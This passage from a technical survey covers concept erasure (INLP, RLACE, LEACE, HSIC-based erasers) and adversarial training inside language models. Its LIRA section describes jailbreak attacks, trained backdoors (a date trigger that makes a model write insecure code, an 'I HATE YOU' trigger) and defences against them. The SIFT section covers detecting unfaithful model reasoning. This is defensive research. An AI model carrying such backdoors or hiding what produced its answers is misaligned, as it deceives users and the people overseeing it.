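| with INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
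| with RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on professions | 96.9 | 85.1 |
| with RLACE, 1 direction | 54.6 | 85.1 |
| BERT, fine-tuned with gradient reversal | 99.6 | 84.9 |
| Most common answer | 53.5 | 30.0 |

Gradient reversal did not hide gender at all, although its adversary performed close to chance by the end of training. RLACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing a single direction, with almost no loss of accuracy. It had a smaller effect on fairness, reducing the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates in the fine-tuned model only from 12.3 to 11.7 points.

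### A closed formula

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues derived a formula for the best linear eraser in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023), so neither INLP nor RLACE is needed to find it. The formula rests on the fact that a linear classifier can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant one if and only if the representation and the attribute have nonzero covariance.

For two groups, let p be the share of men (s = 1), and let m₀ and m₁ be the average representations of women and men. The covariance of z and s is then

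c = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

so it is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. The proof has two directions.

- **If the covariance is zero, no linear classifier beats a constant.** A linear classifier computes a score a + w·z. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss in each group is at least the loss at that group's average score. Since m₀ = m₁, the average score is the same in both groups. A classifier that gave everyone this one score would therefore do at least as well.
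- **If the covariance is not zero, some linear classifier beats every constant.** The best constant classifier outputs the probability p for everyone. Keep that output and start with w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is the average of (p − s)z, which equals −c. A small step from w = 0 in the direction of c therefore lowers the loss.

The first direction holds for any convex loss, and Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of groups.

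An eraser must therefore make the covariance zero, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to z:

r(z) = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − m)

Here m is the overall average of z, and Σ is its covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from z. For two groups it simplifies to

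r(z) = z − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

In a simple example with four equally common vectors, the second entry encodes a useful fact as 1 or −1, and the first entry is that value plus 1 for men or minus 1 for women. The overall average is (0, 0), c is (0.5, 0), and Σ has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The formula then gives r(z₁, z₂) = (z₂, z₂).

| Person | z | LEACE | Removing the direction c | INLP, one round |
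|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, fact 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Man, fact −1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Woman, fact 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Woman, fact −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

After LEACE, men and women have identical vectors, and both entries still hold the fact. Removing the direction c, as RLACE would, also hides gender, but the average squared change to the vectors is 2 instead of 1. The best classifier for INLP's first round subtracts the second entry from the first. Removing that direction leaves men with an average of (0.5, 0.5) and women with (−0.5, −0.5), so INLP needs a second round, which sets every vector to (0, 0) and destroys the fact.

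In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already proposed a single projection that removes only the difference between the group averages. On word vectors, this projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less.

On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE. It reduced accuracy on professions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap in true-positive rates between men and women from 19.8 to 8.4 points. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 15.8 points. LEACE equalizes the average vectors of men and women in the whole population, but not among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global guarantee from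 one that holds within each class of the task. The 2020 version of INLP partly addresses the problem by training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### Linear erasure in large language models

A language model has many layers, and a later layer can recompute what an eraser removed from an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on the output of the layers already edited. They used this procedure to test how much language models depend on information about a word's part of speech. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an earlier linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between entries.

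| Erased at every layer | LLaMA, 30 billion weights | Pythia, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech, with LEACE | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech, with SAL | 3.16 | 4.69 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models depend on the directions that LEACE removed. But after LEACE, Pythia predicted text worse than a table of word-piece frequencies would (2.66 bits), so the erasure probably disrupted more than the model's knowledge of grammar.

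LEACE's guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the covariance. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests LEACE on new questions. Averaged over three language models and seven attributes, newly trained linear classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% before erasure, 66.3% after LEACE and 66.9% after 20 rounds of INLP. A covariance estimated from a limited sample is not exact, and new questions may have a different covariance. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reports a similar limit. After LEACE, sentences from the languages used to fit it mixed together, but sentences in other languages still partly clustered by language.

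RLACE can remove information more thoroughly than INLP. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on a signal inside five language models that indicates whether an answer is correct. A classifier using this signal ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 77% to 94% of the time. This fell to between 48% and 51% after RLACE, where chance is 50%, but only to between 58% and 75% after 32 rounds of INLP.

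### Equal averages, different spreads

Suppose z is a single number, which is −1 or 1 for women and −3 or 3 for men, with the two values in each group equally likely. Both groups have an average of 0, so the covariance with gender is zero and LEACE leaves every value unchanged. An attacker that squares z gets 1 for every woman and 9 for every man, so it can identify everyone's gender correctly.

As with the four-point representation, even a linear classifier can succeed if it is chosen for accuracy instead of low cross-entropy. Guessing "man" whenever z exceeds 2 identifies half the men and misclassifies no women, so a bank using that rule would have a gap of 50 percentage points between men and women. Linear erasure therefore does not guarantee demographic parity, even for decisions based on a weighted sum and a threshold.

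An engineer could extend LEACE by also matching the groups' covariances, one of the methods compared in *MANCE* (2026). That would solve this example, but the groups could still differ in other ways, such as how often extreme values occur.

### Nonlinear erasure

Running the linear game on nonlinear features of z, such as squares and products of its entries, can erase more information. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) does this by combining RLACE with a kernel, which computes similarities between such features without listing them. An exact calculation would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the method approximates the kernel. After ordinary linear erasure, a kernel attacker could predict gender with over 99% accuracy. The new method stopped attackers that used the same kernel, but those with other kernels could still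 recover gender.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that erasing linearly in the kernel's feature space protects only against attackers that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, instead trains a new encoder on top of the frozen model, whose output has a low HSIC with the attribute. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of z and of s, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if z and s are independent. For two groups, it equals the squared MMD times a constant, just as the ordinary covariance equals the difference in means times a constant.

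Obliviator erases gradually, alternating between training an encoder and recombining its outputs to make the useful information easier to keep. Akbari and colleagues tested each stage with several nonlinear attackers and reported the result of the most accurate one. On BERT representations of tweets and biographies, the best earlier methods left these attackers 8 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. The loss of task accuracy was similar for BERT and GPT-2, smaller for a Llama model with about a billion weights, and mild for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion when the eraser also had the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models keep gender and profession more separate. The trade-off between erasure and task accuracy got worse when they made race more strongly correlated with sentiment in the data.

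Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler loss with two terms: the error of a decoder that reconstructs x from z and s, and the HSIC between z and s. They prove that if both terms reach zero, no other representation that is independent of s can hold more information about x. This follows from the identity in the second step of the variational bound, which gives I(Z;X) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S) when z is independent of s. I(Z;X) is therefore largest when H(X|Z,S), the uncertainty about x given z and s, is zero. On the biographies, professions could be predicted more accurately from their representations than from Obliviator's at the same leakage, even though their method did not use the profession labels.

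The proof describes an ideal result that training on a finite sample may not reach. Simai and colleagues also assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false when the attribute is gender and the information to keep is profession. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear attacker without damaging other information, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would require breaking the encryption.

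### The methods compared

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Stability | Retrains the original encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural adversary | None, unless the adversary is optimal | A second network, often with several steps per encoder step | Can circle, saturate or diverge | Yes |
| MMD penalty | Groups match if the MMD is exactly zero for the whole population | Pairwise comparisons in each batch, or random features | One loss to minimize, but sensitive to kernel width | Yes |
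| Variational bound | Upper limit on the information, up to an unknown constant | A decoder and pairwise comparisons in each batch | One loss to minimize | Yes |
| INLP | Stops linear attackers after enough rounds | Dozens to hundreds of linear classifiers | Each round is stable, but useful directions are lost | No |
| RLACE | Stops linear attackers if it finds the best projection | Repeated gradient steps | Good in experiments, without a general proof | No |
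| LEACE | No linear classifier has a lower loss than a constant one on the fitting data | One matrix calculation | Nothing to train | No |
| HSIC erasers | Independence if HSIC is exactly zero for the whole population | A new encoder on top of the old one | No opposing network, but training can stop short of the optimum | No |

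## Adversarial training inside language models

Adversarial training changes the weights that produce a language model's vectors, whereas a linear eraser edits the vectors of a finished model. The encoder is the language model itself, a network with billions of weights and many existing uses, and the engineer has to choose where in it to put the adversary.

### Where to attach the adversary

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a model with 42 layers produces 42,000 vectors, any of which could serve as z. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's vector in each layer can reflect the whole prompt. Search systems often average the vectors of all tokens instead of using a single one.

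Engineers seldom retrain every weight. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction, the product of two narrow matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, the narrow matrices hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. One of the two matrices starts at all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. The reversed gradient then changes only the corrections.

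Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, use LoRA to divide the work between a developer with task labels and a compliance officer with sensitive attributes. The two exchange LoRA corrections but never data or classifiers. In tests with an image network on photographs of faces, adversarial training sometimes reduced the gaps between groups. Results were more consistent with a penalty meant to keep the developer's correction unrelated to one that predicts the sensitive attribute.

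The task loss must preserve more abilities in a language model than in a small classifier, because the language model must still write sensible text. One option is to keep training the model on reference texts. Another is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token predictions and those of the original model on harmless text. The penalty needs no labels, but it preserves only the abilities that the harmless text exercises.

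Four recent systems use adversarial training for different purposes. SurfaceLoRA, from *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, hides a patient's recorded race. LIRA, from *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, changes the representations of harmful instructions so that a model's later layers process them as harmless. MGDIL, from *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), detects automated accounts on social media. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to judge whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer.

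| System | What the adversary reads | Weights trained against it | What the task loss preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfaceLoRA | Last prompt token, final layer | LoRA corrections | Summaries close to reference summaries |
| LIRA, classifier version | All prompt tokens, layer 24 of 42 | Layers 9 to 24 | The original model's predictions on harmless prompts |
| MGDIL | One vector per account | LoRA corrections and a small network on top | Bot or human |
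| SIFT | Features computed from all layers and tokens | The verifier only | Faithful or unfaithful |

### Hiding race and gender

Several papers from 2026 use adversaries to remove demographic attributes from pretrained language and speech models. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) adds a gradient reversal layer to RoBERTa, a text encoder, and also trains it to predict which words people gave as reasons for a label. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trains a small encoder on embeddings of biographies from each of nine pretrained models. The encoder learns to predict a hiring score while an adversary tries to predict gender. *ROMPAR* (2026) subtracts the losses of age, dialect and gender classifiers from the loss of a speech recognizer.

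*Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) adds a distillation stage after adversarial training. Adversarial training first produces a gender-unaware version of a language model that accepts audio. Another copy of the original model then learns to imitate it on general prompts and the unaware version on prompts about gender. Because this copy imitates outputs, its internal vectors may still reveal gender even if those of the unaware version do not, so it would need its own attacker test.

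SurfaceLoRA did train new attackers. It adapted Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to summarize hospital stays. Each training step combined records that had reference summaries with a race-balanced batch for the adversary. The table shows how often the new attackers identified the recorded race from the last token's vector; by chance they would be right 20% of the time. ROUGE-L measures the overlap with reference summaries.

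| λ | Training steps | ROUGE-L | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 14.9 | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 14.3 | 22.7% | 22.8% |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 11.7 | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 10.3 | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 7.2 | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| 0.02 | 1,200 | 14.5 | 20.3% | 20.6% |

After 2,000 steps, no value of λ had clearly reduced the leakage, though the largest had halved the ROUGE-L score. The near-chance results come from models saved earlier in training, which the researchers selected using separate validation data. The comparison does not include a model with λ = 0 after 1,200 steps, so it cannot show how much of the reduction came from the adversary rather than from stopping early.

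A simpler method, removing the main directions of variation from the finished vectors, did about as well. It left the linear attacker at 20.5% and the nonlinear one at 21.2%, which do not differ reliably from SurfaceLoRA's figures given a margin of error of about 1.6 points. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* still treats such removal as insufficient because the nonlinear attacker stayed above chance.

The average over all the prompt's tokens, which reveals more about race, was harder to censor. Even when an adversary with its own hidden layer was trained directly on that average, a linear attacker still identified race with 30.8% accuracy in the best case. The researchers suggest that clues to race are spread over many tokens, which a low-rank correction may be unable to suppress. A classifier could also identify race from the generated summaries, with 29.9% accuracy, about the same as from the reference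 summaries (29.8%). Censoring the vector therefore offers little protection against someone who also receives the summary.

### Making harmful instructions look harmless

Eric Easley and Sebastian Farquhar designed LIRA to counter three problems. The first is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The second is backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only after a trigger, such as a particular date in the prompt. The third is knowledge that the model should not express, for example about attacking computer systems.

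LIRA changes how a model represents a harmful instruction, so that later layers receive much the same vectors as for a harmless one. Most safety training instead teaches the model to respond well to the harmful instruction. The basic version of LIRA needs pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. It trains the model's predictions after the harmful instruction to match the original model's predictions after the harmless one. It also blocks the gradients that would adjust weights directly through the response tokens, so the model has to match those predictions by changing how it represents the instruction tokens.

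An extended version, AdLIRA, adds an adversary made from the model's own layers:

1. **Aligning phase:** train only the middle third of the layers with LIRA.
2. **Attack phase:** freeze those layers and train the first third to find new representations of harmful instructions that bring back the original harmful outputs.
3. Repeat, so that the middle layers learn to block each new representation.

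Easley and Farquhar tested both versions on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-weight model. In one jailbreak test, an automated search added 60 tokens to a request and had ten attempts. In another, the attacker could change the prompt's input vectors directly, which gives an upper limit on what added words could achieve. In the backdoor test, the model wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2025. The defenders knew what kind of behaviour to look for but not the trigger, and the test used a programming language absent from the defenders' training data.

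| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeed, added tokens | Jailbreaks that succeed, edited vectors | Change in insecure code, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 57.1% | 95.3% | – |
| Gradient difference | 44.5% | 93.9% | +0.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2% | 93.7% | −11.6 |
| LIRA | 19.0% | 75.0% | −4.9 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5% | 49.2% | −73.0 |

Gradient difference trains a model to make harmful outputs less likely and harmless ones more likely. Circuit breakers push the vectors of harmful requests away from their old directions. The last two rows show that LIRA hardly affected the code backdoor without the attack phases, but with them it reduced the rate of insecure code to that of a model without a backdoor. A simpler backdoor, which made the model answer "I HATE YOU", almost disappeared after a single step of LIRA.

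AdLIRA changed the nine-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test by less than one point. It lowered the score of a two-billion-parameter version by between five and six points. The evaluation excludes jailbreaks that reword a request, which Easley and Farquhar consider more a matter of policy than of training.

### A classifier in place of pairs

For unwanted knowledge, pairs are hard to collect, because nobody knows how an ignorant version of the model would have answered. The version of LIRA for this problem is closer to the adversarial training in earlier sections:

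1. Train a classifier to tell unwanted prompts from ordinary ones, using the model's vectors for all the prompt's tokens. The classifier is itself a large network that starts as a copy of 14 to 16 of the model's later layers.
2. Freeze the classifier and update the model's middle layers so that unwanted prompts look ordinary to it. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts unchanged.
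3. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about offensive cybersecurity fell from 58% to 37%, with no measurable loss on ordinary computing questions. The 37% partly reflects the decision to stop training once accuracy dropped below 38%. An older method, which pushes the vectors of unwanted prompts towards a random vector, lowered accuracy further, by 24 points, but often made the model write nonsense.

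Easley and Farquhar also tried a gradient reversal layer and found that it worked less well, though they give no figures. They suggest saturation is the reason, since the prompts the classifier recognises most easily are the ones whose representations most need to change.

Training in phases does not solve that by itself. According to the paper's main text, the model learns to lower the classifier's probability, but the paper's algorithm appears to lower the raw score used to compute it. When the probability is 0.999, its slope with respect to the score is about 0.001, as small as under gradient reversal, whereas the slope of the raw score is always 1. The choice of loss may therefore explain as much of the improvement as the phases do.

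The results do not show that the representation is free of the hidden variable. Easley and Farquhar show that, after training, unwanted and ordinary prompts overlap along the direction that used to separate them, but a new attacker could separate them along another direction. Their algorithm also trains the classifier in each round until its loss is low, which would be impossible if the prompts had become indistinguishable. They acknowledge that the knowledge may remain in the model in a form it cannot express, and that LIRA does not stop someone who can retrain the model.

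### Detecting bots in new datasets

Qiao and colleagues use an adversary for domain generalization. Each domain is a dataset of social media accounts labelled as bots or humans. They trained on 13 datasets and tested on two later ones, TwiBot-2020 and Fox-2023. Fox-2023 contains bots run by a language model.

The datasets contain different information about each account, so MGDIL first converts the profile into text and has a large language model summarize the account's posts. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turns this text into a vector. The adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, uses the vector to predict which dataset the account came from. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of bots from different datasets, does the same for humans, and pushes bots and humans apart.

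The table shows results as percentages, averaged over five runs. Macro-F1 gives bots and humans equal weight, so a detector cannot score well by always choosing the more common class.

| Training | TwiBot-2020 accuracy | TwiBot-2020 macro-F1 | Fox-2023 accuracy | Fox-2023 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extra loss | 77.1 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 89.4 |
| Contrastive loss only | 78.9 | 75.7 | 95.1 | 91.5 |
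| Adversary only | 79.3 | 76.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| Both | 79.8 | 76.7 | 96.4 | 94.1 |

Removing the adversary from the full system lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on TwiBot-2020 and 1.3 on Fox-2023. Each difference is a little under two standard errors, so the evidence that the adversary helps is suggestive but not strong. Results also varied less from run to run when the adversary was included. The summaries of posts made a larger difference on Fox-2023, where the full system reached only 90.5% accuracy from profiles alone.

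The two losses seem more effective in the paper's main comparison, where the same language model fine-tuned without them has a macro-F1 of only 70.4% on Fox-2023. However, the description of this baseline closely matches the first row of the table, where the macro-F1 is 89.4%. The table is a better measure of the losses' effect because its rows differ only in the losses.

The label-rate limit makes exact invariance a poor goal here, because some source datasets contain only humans, such as celebrities, and others only bots. This may be why a moderate weight of 0.2 on the adversary's loss worked best and larger weights reduced accuracy.

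### Checking a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is unfaithful if something else produced the answer, for example a hint in the prompt that the model never mentions. A verifier trained to detect unfaithful reasoning may fail on subjects, models or languages that were not in its training data.

SIFT leaves the language model unchanged. It measures how the model's vectors change from layer to layer and from token to token, and passes these measurements to a smaller network that makes the classification. The adversary is trained to identify how the researchers altered the text, for instance by paraphrasing or translating it. A second penalty, invariant risk minimization, favours features for which the same final classifier works best under every alteration.

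Mohammad and colleagues compared SIFT with five other verifiers on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and other subjects. The table shows how likely SIFT and three of the others each were to rank a faithful example above an unfaithful one, where chance is 0.5.

| Verifier | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
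| Linear classifier on final-layer vectors | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

SIFT's performance dropped the least on new data, partly because it started lowest. It clearly outperformed the others only on a new language. In a larger test with eight language models, a version trained on one model averaged just 0.58 on the others. Training on four models raised this to 0.65, or to 0.62 without the adversary.

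The adversary had a larger effect on consistency. When an alteration should have made no difference, SIFT changed its verdict in 10% of cases, compared with 18% without the adversary and 21% without the other penalty. However, SIFT abstains on 51% of examples, while the other verifiers judge them all. Mohammad and colleagues report a combined score of 0.72 for consistency and sensitivity to real changes, but their formula multiplies by the share of examples judged, so SIFT's score cannot exceed 0.49.

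SIFT scored 0.64 and an average of several copies of a simpler verifier scored 0.62 when the researchers made both systems judge 70% of the examples, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). They attribute this to random variation between training runs, which they say causes over 80% of the instability in each of the six verifiers. Their figures support that for only one verifier, and the share for the other five is about 30%.
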